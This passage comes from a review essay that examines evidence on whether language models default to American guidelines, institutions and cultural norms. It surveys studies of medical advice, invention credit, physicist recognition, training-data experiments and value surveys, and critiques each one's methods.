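Romania has the lowest score, but every Romanian answer was at least partly correct, while 13% of the British ones were wrong. These differences may have more to do with the marking than with the model. Italy and Romania had no national guidelines that covered every case, so local surgeons judged the answers by accepted practice. For Canada, the researchers used North American guidelines, so an American answer could have counted as a correct Canadian one.

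### Contrary evidence from Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did not find the worse performance in Kenya that one would expect from models' failures on Norway. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, had built GPT-4o into its medical records system. Staff could press a button during a consultation to get the model's comments on the patient's notes. The developers had not trained the model on Kenyan data or given it Kenyan guidelines.

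Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, with the health ministry's guidelines available for reference. They judged the model's advice to be fully or mostly in agreement with local guidelines in 99% of cases. Only seven answers did not suit the patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources. But the doctors found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug or a missed diagnosis.

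A few errors look like imported norms. The model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Agweyu and colleagues also write that inappropriate advice often involved tests the clinics didn't have or drugs not on local lists. This seems inconsistent with their counts, in which reviewers labelled only three of the 115 harmful answers as unsuited to the culture or context. Reviewers may have recorded some of these cases as unsuitable drugs instead.

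The Kenyan and French results can both be right because the studies sampled different questions. Bazerbachi and colleagues kept only cases in which guidelines conflict. The patients in Nairobi mostly had coughs, stomach complaints and other common problems, for which many countries recommend much the same treatment. If a model followed foreign guidelines in 90% of conflicts, but conflicts came up in only 1% of consultations, its advice would still suit the country 99.1% of the time. Researchers can use conflicting cases to test which guidelines a model favors, but they need a sample of ordinary cases to measure how often that preference matters.

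The model in Kenya also had more context, because it received a full set of notes written by a local clinician. Those notes would have contained clues such as local drug names and abbreviations, whereas a member of the public might type one line.

In a second Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) specified the location in the prompt. They told five models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers to 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. For agreement with guidelines, the models averaged 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5, and Kenyan clinicians averaged 2.86.

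The best of the five was o3, the same model that got only 11 of the 30 non-American imaging guidelines right. The choice of cases again explains part of the difference. The rating scale was also easier to score well on, since a long and sensible answer can get a 4 without matching any particular guideline. The models wrote several hundred words per case and the clinicians about 100, and the physicians often disagreed about the scores. Still, the result suggests that stating the country is enough for much of everyday medicine.

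### Who gets the credit

Testing framings requires a different kind of conflict, where several answers are defensible and the test shows which of them a model brings up. Disputed inventions work well. Russians, for example, credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi.

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 11 models on 21 such disputes in 12 languages and collected 75,896 answers. About 60% presented the credit as open, 35% named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 4.6% gave one name as settled fact. The 4.6% figure understates how often models would do this in ordinary use, because most of the prompts named two rivals ("Who invented X, A or B?"). When the prompt was just "Who invented X?", 11.2% of answers gave a single name as fact.

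The share also varied a lot by subject. It was 24% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, 10% for the aeroplane, and zero for calculus.

The language of the question affected who appeared in the answer. The table shows how often answers named each claimant.

| Claimant | Claim | Asked in the claimant's language | Asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
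| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Printing | 71% (Korean) | 59% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | 99% (English) | 98% |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | 100% (English) | 100% |

After adjusting for factors such as answer length and the claimant's prominence, Guey and colleagues estimated that asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.8. A claimant who would otherwise be mentioned half the time would then be mentioned 64% of the time. With the plain question, the factor was 3, which would raise that share to 75%.

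Someone who asks in English gets the claimants who are famous among English speakers every time, and the others less consistently. Nothing in the answer shows that the same question in Portuguese might have produced a different account.

Two language models marked the answers and agreed 98.4% of the time on which claimants an answer named, but people have not yet checked a sample. The markers might have recognised a name more easily in its own script, but the effect was still there, though smaller, among claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet. Nine of the 12 languages are European, and only one dispute had a main claimant from China. Most of the subjects are more likely to be covered in encyclopedias and schoolbooks than in journals, so the results are good evidence that language affects who gets credit but poor evidence that published research does.

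### Which country's institutions

Questions about public services are a simpler case, because the answer usually shows which country the model assumes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* used short prompts with all references to countries removed, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". It tested four American models and three Chinese ones. The table combines the published results for the two groups.

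| Language and instruction | Assumed the US | Assumed China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% |
| English, "Give only one answer" | 75% | 1% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% |
| Chinese, "Give only one answer" | 2% | 53% |

When the models were not told to give a single answer, most English answers compared several countries or stayed general. Adding that instruction tripled the share of English answers that assumed the United States, but hardly changed how often Chinese answers assumed China. The 75% therefore measures how often English answers assume American rules when the models are told to give a single answer, not how often ordinary English answers do.

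The developer's home country mattered less than the language. When the models had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed the United States 81% of the time and the American models 70%.

*WildSEEK* used its scoring rule for American defaults to grade models' answers to real questions from chatbot users. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed on 9.1% of questions without web search and 13.1% with it.

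These rates are lower than the 24% for public services partly because many of the questions, such as "Foods high in protein", have much the same answer everywhere. The failure rate must be higher among questions whose answers depend on the country.

Search also had a slightly worse effect than the paper's summary suggests. It significantly reduced the American default only for Gemini. The paper reports no significant effect for the other two models, but it tested only for reductions. Since the overall rate rose while Gemini's fell, the rate presumably rose for at least one of the other two.

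A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the answers. Checked against a sample that two of the researchers had marked by hand, 87% of the failures it reported were real, and it caught 75% of the real failures. These rates cover all the study's criteria. If they also hold for American defaults, the true failure rate without search is about 10.6% (9.1 × 0.87 ÷ 0.75). A marker with an American default of its own might miss the answers that share it, which is why the study of public services used bilingual people as markers.

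### Knowing a tradition and endorsing it

A good default is hardest to define for traditional medicine. A model can describe what a tradition teaches without recommending its treatments, and a test that doesn't distinguish between the two will penalise sensible medical advice.

*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested medical models on African herbal medicine with multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. The models consistently favoured Western treatments when the prompt gave no examples. Bui and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that about 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care.

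That figure describes what people use, not whether it works. If someone with malaria asks what to take, a model that names a drug proven in trials gives the right answer in Lagos as well as in London. But a model that could not identify which plants local healers use for fever, or whether any of them interacts with the drug, would lack knowledge it should have. A preference for Western treatments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the question called for a description or for advice.

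Tibetan medicine has a written canon, the *Four Tantras*, so testers can ask what it teaches without asking whether it is true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TreeProbe*, used it to write 4,719 questions in Tibetan about 467 diseases. Each of the 3,289 multiple-choice questions has four options:

- the answer that Tibetan medicine gives
- a wrong answer in Tibetan medical terms
- the answer that traditional Chinese medicine would give
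- the answer that modern biomedicine would give

To produce the last two, a Tibetan medicine expert rewrote each question as a neutral description of the patient in Chinese. Three doctors of Chinese medicine and three biomedical doctors then answered it without seeing the Tibetan answer. A model's wrong answers therefore show whether it has learned Tibetan concepts poorly and mixes them up, or keeps answering from a different system, such as biomedicine.

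The best model, Qwen3.5, scored 61% when given no example, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest with 41%. Guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 16% of the questions about diet right. Since that is worse than guessing, something must have drawn it towards particular wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the models drifted towards outside systems, some to biomedicine and others to Chinese medicine. They measure this with the formula

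drift = ln[(Chinese + biomedical + 0.5) ÷ (wrong Tibetan + 0.5)]

where each term is the number of times the model chose that kind of wrong answer. If a model makes 100 mistakes, of which 20 are Chinese, 50 biomedical and 30 Tibetan, its drift is ln(70.5 ÷ 30.5), or 0.84. The paper treats any value above zero as drift towards outside systems. But two of the three wrong options come from outside, so a model that picks wrong answers at random will score about ln 2, or 0.69. The example's 0.84 is only slightly above that, and a value of 0.5 would mean that the model made fewer outside mistakes than chance predicts.

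A model may also score low because it reads Tibetan poorly, even if it knows the *Four Tantras* well. Asking the same questions in Chinese or English would show how much this matters. GPT-5.4 may have an advantage because it drafted the questions and the correct answers before experts revised them.

### How a conflict test can mislead

The result can depend on which conflicts between guidelines are tested. Suppose that in all 30 imaging cases the French guideline had differed from everyone else's. A model that followed the international majority would then have chosen the American recommendation all 30 times, even with no preference for American advice. Bazerbachi and colleagues compared each American recommendation with only one alternative, so their figures can't rule this out. The most informative cases would be those in which the American guideline differs from all the others. Conflicts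 between two other countries, such as France and Canada, would also help show whether the models prefer American sources in particular or whichever source is better known.

A model's habit of suggesting one type of scan can look like a national preference. If the American guideline recommended CT and the other country's guideline recommended MRI in 25 of 30 cases, a model that always suggested CT would match the American guideline in those 25 cases. In a balanced set of cases, each country's guideline would recommend each scan equally often.

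Testers can guard against choosing convenient cases by setting the selection rules in advance, as Guey and colleagues did for their disputes. Guey and colleagues also included a dispute that should show no language effect, over credit for magnetic resonance imaging. The main claimants are all associated with English, so a large effect would have pointed to a fault in the method. They found little or no effect.

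Graders bring their own country's habits to their ratings. The two neuroradiologists who marked the imaging answers both worked in Lille, but they had to judge whether the answers followed British and American guidelines as well as French ones. They agreed on 93% of ratings, but two people with the same training can both be wrong. Bui and colleagues describe the reverse problem in HealthBench, a widely used medical test. Diet advice for Indian women lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. Local graders are the right people to judge whether advice suits local conditions, though they may have other loyalties. For example, Penda Health recruited the doctors who reviewed the advice given in its own clinics.

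The last mistake is to treat a question's language as a sign of the user's location. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. If a tester marks an answer as correct because it assumes that a question in Chinese comes from China, the tester rewards a guess that would mislead a Chinese student in Germany. Marking an answer to a question in French as biased because it assumes the user is in the United States is a similar mistake, since the user could live in Boston.

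Testers can avoid this by varying language and location separately. A tester could ask about unemployment insurance in Chinese and in English, stating in each language that the user lives in Germany, then China, then the United States. The rules in the answer should change with the country and stay the same across languages. If a Chinese speaker in Germany still gets China's rules, the language is overriding the user's stated location.

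## Finding out whether the scholarly record is the cause

A chatbot that answers open questions by American rules could have learned this from research papers, the rest of the English-language web, Wikipedia, or the example answers and ratings used in post-training. Some of the apparent default may also come from how testers worded their questions. Several of these causes can operate together, but each would have different observable effects.

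| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Adding or removing a region's papers changes the default while other text stays fixed | The default stays the same |
| English-language web | The default is just as strong on topics with little research, such as school terms | The default appears only on heavily researched topics |
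| Wikipedia | Answers change after an article appears | Answers change just as much without an article |
| Post-training | The default appears or grows after pretraining | The base model already has it at full strength |
| Wording of the test | The default moves or disappears when testers reword the question | The default survives rewording |

The causes also overlap, since a Wikipedia article may summarise papers, and someone who rates a model's answers may have learned a guideline at medical school. The direct effect of research is how much the model's answers would change if only the papers in the training data changed. The total effect also includes the influence of news reports, guidelines and encyclopedia articles that rely on those papers, and could be much larger.

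*Position* (2026) calls for more research on how training shapes models and lists the erasure of cultures and languages as an open problem. It argues that testing finished models doesn't explain where in training such failures arise.

### Counting what a model has seen

Researchers can count how much text in an open corpus is about each country and compare the counts with the model's answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) applies this method to politics, comparing the policy stances in open training data with the models' stances at each stage of training. Counting can also rule out some explanations. For example, a model can't have learned a finding from a corpus that doesn't contain it.

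The web could produce an American default even without journal articles. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag a sample of CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, for cultural content and location. Of the English documents tagged with both, 18% were about the United States, 8% about India and 4% about the United Kingdom. A model trained only on these documents would get more than twice as many about American culture as about any other country's.

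Counting is weak evidence because countries with a lot of research usually have a lot of web text too. To separate their effects, an auditor needs cases where the two differ, such as a crop disease that a country's scientists have studied heavily but its newspapers and websites rarely mention.

Uneven exposure doesn't always produce a regional gap. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, gave eight open models the time in one city and asked for the time in another, using 289 cities in 217 countries. They found no clear disadvantage for any region. Llama 3 70B did best on African cities and worse on North American ones, perhaps because few African countries observe daylight saving time. Accuracy was higher for place names that the model could predict easily, which suggests that those names were common in its training data, though predictability is only a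 proxy for counting how often they appear there.

### A hundred thousand physicists

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) went further and looked for a causal effect. They asked three models to describe the research, affiliations, collaborators and contributions of each of 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, or to answer "Not recognized". They counted a physicist as recognised only if the description matched the records. The table gives their estimates for physicists with similar citations, output and career stage. The last column gives the share with a Wikipedia page, adjusted for the same factors.

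| Region | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 3.28% | 1.64% | 1.02% | 1.63% |
| Oceania | 2.30% | 1.26% | 0.59% | 1.42% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.09% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.04% | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| Latin America | 1.21% | 0.41% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Africa | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.37% | 0.55% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.65% | 0.31% | 0.60% |

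Claude recognised North American physicists 4.2 times as often as comparable Asian ones. The estimates for African physicists are rough (the 95% interval for GPT-4o is 0.05% to 0.69%), but all three models have the same general pattern.

Wikipedia is also skewed toward North American physicists, who were 2.7 times as likely as Asian ones to have a page. Liu and colleagues conclude that models make under-representation worse than it is on Wikipedia. For this pair of regions, that is true of Claude and GPT-4o, but Gemini's ratio of 2.5 is slightly lower than Wikipedia's.

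Since the estimates hold citations constant, the remaining gap can't simply be due to North Americans having more of them. But the adjustment also removes part of what an audit of research skew is meant to measure. If physicists over-cite American work and models favour well-cited people, the adjusted estimates exclude that effect of the scholarly record. The paper gives no unadjusted figures by region, so we can't tell how much was removed. It does give them by gender, and Claude's gap between men and women shrank from 2.0 percentage points to 0.8 after the adjustment, so differences in citations, output and career stage accounted for more than half of it.

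Ambiguous names may also have lowered the Asian figures. The prompt contained only a name, and many Chinese physicists share the same name in Roman letters. If a model accurately describes a different Wei Zhang from the one the researchers meant, the answer counts as a failure. Ambiguity probably matters less for Africa and Latin America. Adding each physicist's university to the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from ambiguous names.

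### The effect of a Wikipedia page

GPT-4o was 7 percentage points more likely to recognise physicists with a Wikipedia page than similar physicists without one. The gap was 10 points for Claude and 11 for Gemini. This association could just reflect fame, since famous people get both Wikipedia pages and news coverage.

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a natural experiment, a situation in which outside events do roughly what an experimenter would have done. They date the end of Claude 3's training data to October 2023 and the end of Claude 3.5's to April 2024. In between, 53 of the physicists got a Wikipedia page. The researchers compared them with similar physicists, giving each member of the comparison group the weight

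weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that someone with that record would get a page. A physicist with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25. This makes the comparison group resemble the 53 in citations, output and career stage.

The estimated gain from a page was 27 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 37), which means Claude recognised about 14 more of the 53 than it would have without the pages. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the interval is well above zero.

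Rising fame is a more serious problem. Wikipedia's editors often create a page when a scientist wins a prize, dies or gets into the news, and the same event produces articles that enter the training data. Citation counts change too slowly to reflect this. A good check would be to test physicists whose pages appeared just after April 2024. Their fame was rising too, but Claude 3.5 could not have learned from their pages. If it recognised them almost as often as physicists who already had pages, publicity would explain most of the 27 points.

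Claude 3.5 also differs from Claude 3 in more than its training dates. The comparison group corrects for this only if the newer model improved equally for both groups. It may have improved most for moderately famous people, who are also the ones likely to get new pages. The paper doesn't report how many of the 53 the older model already recognised. The estimate would also be too high if the 53 had more distinctive names than the comparison group.

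Even if the 27 points are right, Wikipedia pages explain little of the regional gap, because so few physicists have one. The shares with a page in North America and Asia differ by 1.03 percentage points. If each page adds 27 points to the chance of recognition, the extra pages add

1.03% × 27 ≈ 0.28 percentage points

to the North American rate. Claude's gap between the two regions is 2.5 points, so the pages would account for about 11% of it. Using the 10-point association instead gives 4%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as news, university websites, papers or the problem with names.

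The result makes indirect routes from papers to models more believable. A physicist's papers may lead to a prize, the prize to a Wikipedia page, and the page to a model recognising the physicist. Removing the papers from the training data would leave that route intact. But recognising a scientist is only recall, and a model could fail to recognise the person who ran a fertiliser trial and still recommend the rate the trial found.

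### Adding and removing data

A stronger method is to train several models from scratch and change one thing at a time. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did this in *MAPLE* with English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. They trained some models on one continent's news, some on three continents' and some on all four. Every model was trained on 41.9 billion tokens, so none had more text than another.

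Models trained on a single continent's news predicted that continent's articles better than articles from elsewhere. Leaving a continent's news out of the training data made predictions of that news worse. Labelling the training articles with their web address, country and continent did not make up for the missing text. Regional text therefore affects how well a model predicts writing from that region, but better predictions don't necessarily change what the model assumes by default.

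Another of their tests, more relevant to defaults, used 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census figures. The researchers named one country and then another, and checked whether the model's preference switched to the right answer each time. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one trained on unlabelled articles switched correctly in 21.4% of pairs, and the one trained on labelled articles in 24.1%. Both had learned from the same news, so the difference came from how the text was presented, though chance could account for some of it because each version had only one training run.

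*Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) compared existing models. On value surveys, the standard chat version of Llama 3 8B leaned strongly towards American answers, while a version with added Chinese training leaned towards Chinese ones. Further training can evidently shift a model's answers, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Chinese language from that of the content of the added text.

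The experiments on regional defaults discussed so far cannot show that research papers cause such a default, because none of them isolates scholarly text. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on news only. Liu and colleagues suggest adding and removing training data as future work.

Researchers could use the maize example to test whether the scholarly record is the cause by training four models on the same general text. One would also get the papers on highland fertiliser trials and highland farming websites, another only the papers, another only the websites, and the last neither. Unrelated text would keep the total amount equal. After identical post-training, the researchers would ask each model how much nitrogen maize needs. If the answer moved from 150 kilograms towards 60 whenever the papers were included, with or without the websites, the papers would be a cause. If only the websites moved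 it, the direct effect of the papers would be small.

Such an experiment could be run on one machine with four graphics processors. Mukherjee and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models each took about five days to train on such a machine, so four would take about three weeks. But a model that small might recall few research findings whatever it had learned from, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that the scholarly record has none. Continuing to train a larger open model would help, although its original corpus might already contain some of the trials.

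### Before and after post-training

Some developers publish both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the finished one. Comparing the two shows whether a default appears during pretraining or afterwards. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared geopolitical preferences in seven such pairs. For six of the seven developers, post-training moved the model's answers towards the developer's own country or region, while the base models were often much more neutral.

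*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found that models shifted towards American opinions after tuning on human preferences. It used 2,556 questions from international surveys and compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and the reverse was true afterwards.

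Pretraining probably did not give all these models Nigerian views. A base model has not learned to answer questions reliably, so it may spread its probability fairly evenly over the options. Suppose Nigerians split 50–50 on a question and Americans split 80–20. A base model that answers evenly will match the Nigerian split. Even if pretraining gave it a slight lean toward the majority American answer, it may match the American split only after post-training teaches it to answer firmly. Neutral answers from a base model are therefore weak evidence that it had no preference.

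There is also direct evidence that pretraining leaves preferences that later training doesn't fully remove. A reward model scores answers during post-training and is supposed to represent what human raters prefer. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

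They then trained their own reward models on the same human preferences. The difference between Llama and Gemma narrowed, but it lasted until the training data reached roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Even then, Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from the other two. These values are not regional, but the result shows that a reward model can carry preferences from pretraining as well as from raters, so a preference that appears in post-training did not necessarily come from the raters.

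*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked base models' stances on political topics through the several stages of post-training. Most of the change came from training on example answers, often very early. Training a small Llama model on one set of examples, WildChat, made its answers on immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral. Another set, Alpaca, raised neutrality by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15.

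WildChat consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model trained on another company's chatbot conversations may therefore pick up that chatbot's defaults, even if its developer hires no raters. This is one way a model from China or France could end up with an American default.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the next stage, tuning on preferred and rejected answers, usually changes little, because the two answers often express similar values. In their results on climate change, however, two of the three tuning methods raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points.

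Work on other models suggests that both pretraining and post-training matter. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias at each stage of Olmo 3 7B. What it calls deep bias was mostly present after pretraining and changed little afterward, while shallow bias kept growing. The overall measure roughly doubled to 36% after training on example answers and reached 52% by the end. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to put cultural norms ahead of a person's own preferences, but it had the opposite effect on Llama and, slightly, on Qwen. The answer may therefore differ between developers.

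Post-training could strengthen a default partly because its examples rarely involve a particular place. Sahu and colleagues tagged 65% of their web documents as having cultural content, but only 12% of the example prompts in a dataset from the Olmo 3 project. Their method exaggerates the drop, in part because about 88% of the web documents were in languages other than English, a very different mix from Olmo 3's pretraining data. They also tagged whole web documents but only the prompts in post-training data, and a long document has more chances to mention a local custom. The share also fell within individual subjects, from 30% to 6% in medicine. These figures measure opportunities to learn local differences, but don't show that losing those opportunities causes a default.

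None of these comparisons tested which country's research findings a model uses. Post-training might make a model's opinions more American without changing its answers about fertiliser or fracture risk.

### What value surveys can show

Models can also be compared by their developers' countries. Chinese and French models had the same American default in the brain-scan tests, which would be unexpected if a model's default came mainly from its makers' own culture. Explaining why they share it is harder, and value surveys have led to two competing explanations.

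Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten questions from international surveys and placed the answers on a map of 107 countries. One axis of the map runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. The models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and the researchers attributed this to the training data.

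Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test in May and July 2026 with 12 models, using 88 countries to draw the map. All ten models they could place landed in the self-expressive half, including four from China. They argue that this result reflects the survey, as researchers have given it to models, more than the training data. They say the pattern also holds for a Saudi–Chinese model. But the only such model in the test, AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question on national pride, so it has no position on the map.

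To judge how reliable the positions are, Nguyen and Ahmad compared noise with signal for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, which is as large as the distance between some countries. Precise claims such as "this model is closest to Sweden" are therefore unreliable.

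The shared lean can still be real when the ratio is high, because the formula compares models with each other and not with countries. Suppose countries' average answers to a question range from 2 to 9, and all 12 models answer between 8.5 and 9. The models differ so little that small shifts in their answers when the question is reworded push the ratio above 1, even though they all lean the same way. The lean also persisted through the changes of tone, which on average pushed models further towards self-expression.

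However, being in the same half of the map is only a weak resemblance. The two smallest Qwen models were about 4 units from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was 3 units from its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

The Chinese models' positions don't rule out training data as the cause either. A Chinese company can train on English web pages or on answers from American chatbots, and neither study examined the models' training data. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked everything in English, and the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

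Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different survey and compared eight models with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, and the two from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were furthest from China. Luther and Brown also concluded that training data must be the cause, without examining any. Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4, both American, were closest to Iran. Neither their developers nor their data easily explains this result, which is a reason to be cautious about the method.

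Tao and colleagues found evidence that several GPT models answered ten questions more like people in some rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Nguyen and Ahmad's result is a reason for caution about any one model's position. Neither result is evidence about the effect of research papers, since a model could learn to answer questions about God, abortion or national pride without training on any journal articles.

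### Knowledge that a model does not express

If a model has learned a region's answer but gives another one, missing data can't be the whole explanation. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested this in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* by asking 18 open models for mythological figures, such as the supreme sky god, from ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish and Chinese.

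On average, the models named the right figure 26% of the time. When they could choose from ten names, one from each tradition, they were right 67% of the time. In a third test, the researchers gave each model the name and trained a simple classifier to identify the tradition from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right 79% of the time, but the spelling of the names alone was enough to get 60% right.

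The models clearly recognised many names that they could not produce. The paper's further claim, that models replace less familiar figures with ones from dominant traditions, has less support. Wrong answers tended to be refusals, vague replies or other figures from the right tradition. The main evidence for replacement comes from the multiple-choice test, where about half of the errors on Roman figures were their Greek counterparts. Only one model did better when asked in the tradition's own language, and only by one point.

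In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out knowledge that models have but don't express. They gave small Gemma and Llama models creative writing prompts that named no country and compared the models' internal activity with typical patterns for 22 countries. About 33% of the responses were closest to the pattern for the United States and 27% to that for the United Kingdom. None of the 22 countries was in South America or sub-Saharan Africa, so no response could be matched to a country in either region.

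Researchers then strengthened the pattern for a chosen country while the model wrote. Two AI judges compared the results for Gemma 2 9B with what it wrote when simply told the user's country. They preferred the strengthened version by 48% to 24% for cultural faithfulness and by 53% to 17% for rare details. The method adds no new facts, so any accurate detail must already have been in the model, but the judges could have mistaken invented details for rare ones.

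The same gap between knowledge and behavior can appear in ordinary advice. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 8B had learned a taboo but gave advice that broke it when a question in English implied the culture without naming it.

A weaker example comes from academic writing. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. A classifier could identify the nationality from the model's internal activity 97% of the time, though the researchers found no significant difference between the full texts. Each prompt stated the nationality, so the classifier may have detected that instruction rather than any knowledge of how British and Chinese academics write.

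Igbo culture, from south-eastern Nigeria, is a contrary case. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built a test from local sources and had native speakers check it. Most models lacked the knowledge even in English, and asking in Igbo mainly made their language worse. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge in Igbo. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice questions can make pattern-matching look like understanding, so the 67% in the mythology test may overstate understanding.

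Skewed training data can cause a model to give the wrong answer even when it has stored the right one, because models recall rare facts less reliably. For example, if a model has stored the figure for highland maize but still answers with the prairie figure, the reason could be that its training data covers more prairie trials.

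## Rebalancing the training data and supplying local sources

A developer who wants a chatbot to give highland farmers the figure of 60 kilograms can add highland research to the training data, repeat the highland research already there more often, or have software look up the highland farm service's leaflet while the model answers. Further training of a large model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a document's influence is hard to remove afterwards. Looking up the leaflet is much cheaper, but it only works if the leaflet is somewhere the software searches.

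### Widening the pool

Some of the missing research is already online. SciELO and Redalyc host open-access journals, mostly from Latin America, and African Journals Online hosts African ones. University repositories hold theses, which may report local field trials that never became journal articles. Adding these collections to the training data should bring in mostly new text. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of pages overlapped between Common Corpus, which draws heavily on PDF collections, and the 1,000 biggest websites in FineWeb, a large web corpus. Nobody knows how much the extra papers would change a model's defaults.

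BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, was an early attempt to choose training sources by hand. More than a thousand people took part in BigScience, the project behind it. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes BLOOM's 1.6 terabytes of training text. Participants chose the sources for 62% of it, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Only 30% of the corpus was in English, and 12.9% was in French. The research sources included HAL, France's national open archive. HAL mostly holds work by researchers in France, so it probably added much more research from France than from Senegal or Haiti.

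African languages other than Arabic still had only 0.4 gigabytes, about 0.03% of the corpus's text in human languages. Arabic had 4.6% of the corpus. Inviting speakers of a language to help does not supply text that nobody has digitised.

Some of BigScience's processing rules also worked against small research sites. The team collected pages from 614 suggested websites through Common Crawl but kept only ordinary web pages, not PDFs, so a journal that published its articles as PDFs would have contributed at most its abstracts. The team also dropped any site with less than 2 megabytes of text, roughly 65 articles of 5,000 words, so even a journal that a participant had suggested by name could have contributed nothing.

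Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, covers far more languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. But nearly all the non-English text comes from web crawls, and they list no research repository among their sources. Training this way might improve a model's Swahili without improving its coverage of Kenyan research.

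Translating a Spanish trial report into English could get it past an English-only filter, but errors in technical text can be serious. If a translator changed "hectare" to "acre", 60 kilograms per hectare would become 60 per acre, which is about 148 per hectare and almost exactly the prairie figure. Translation quality also varies by language. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) had to replace the open model they first used to translate news articles because it did badly in some of their languages. They were translating only into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which all have far more online text than Quechua or Wolof.

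### Adapting an existing model

Some public projects train a model from scratch. *ALIA 40b*, for example, describes a Spanish model trained on 9.37 trillion tokens of code and text in 35 European languages. A cheaper approach is to continue training a company's open model on local text.

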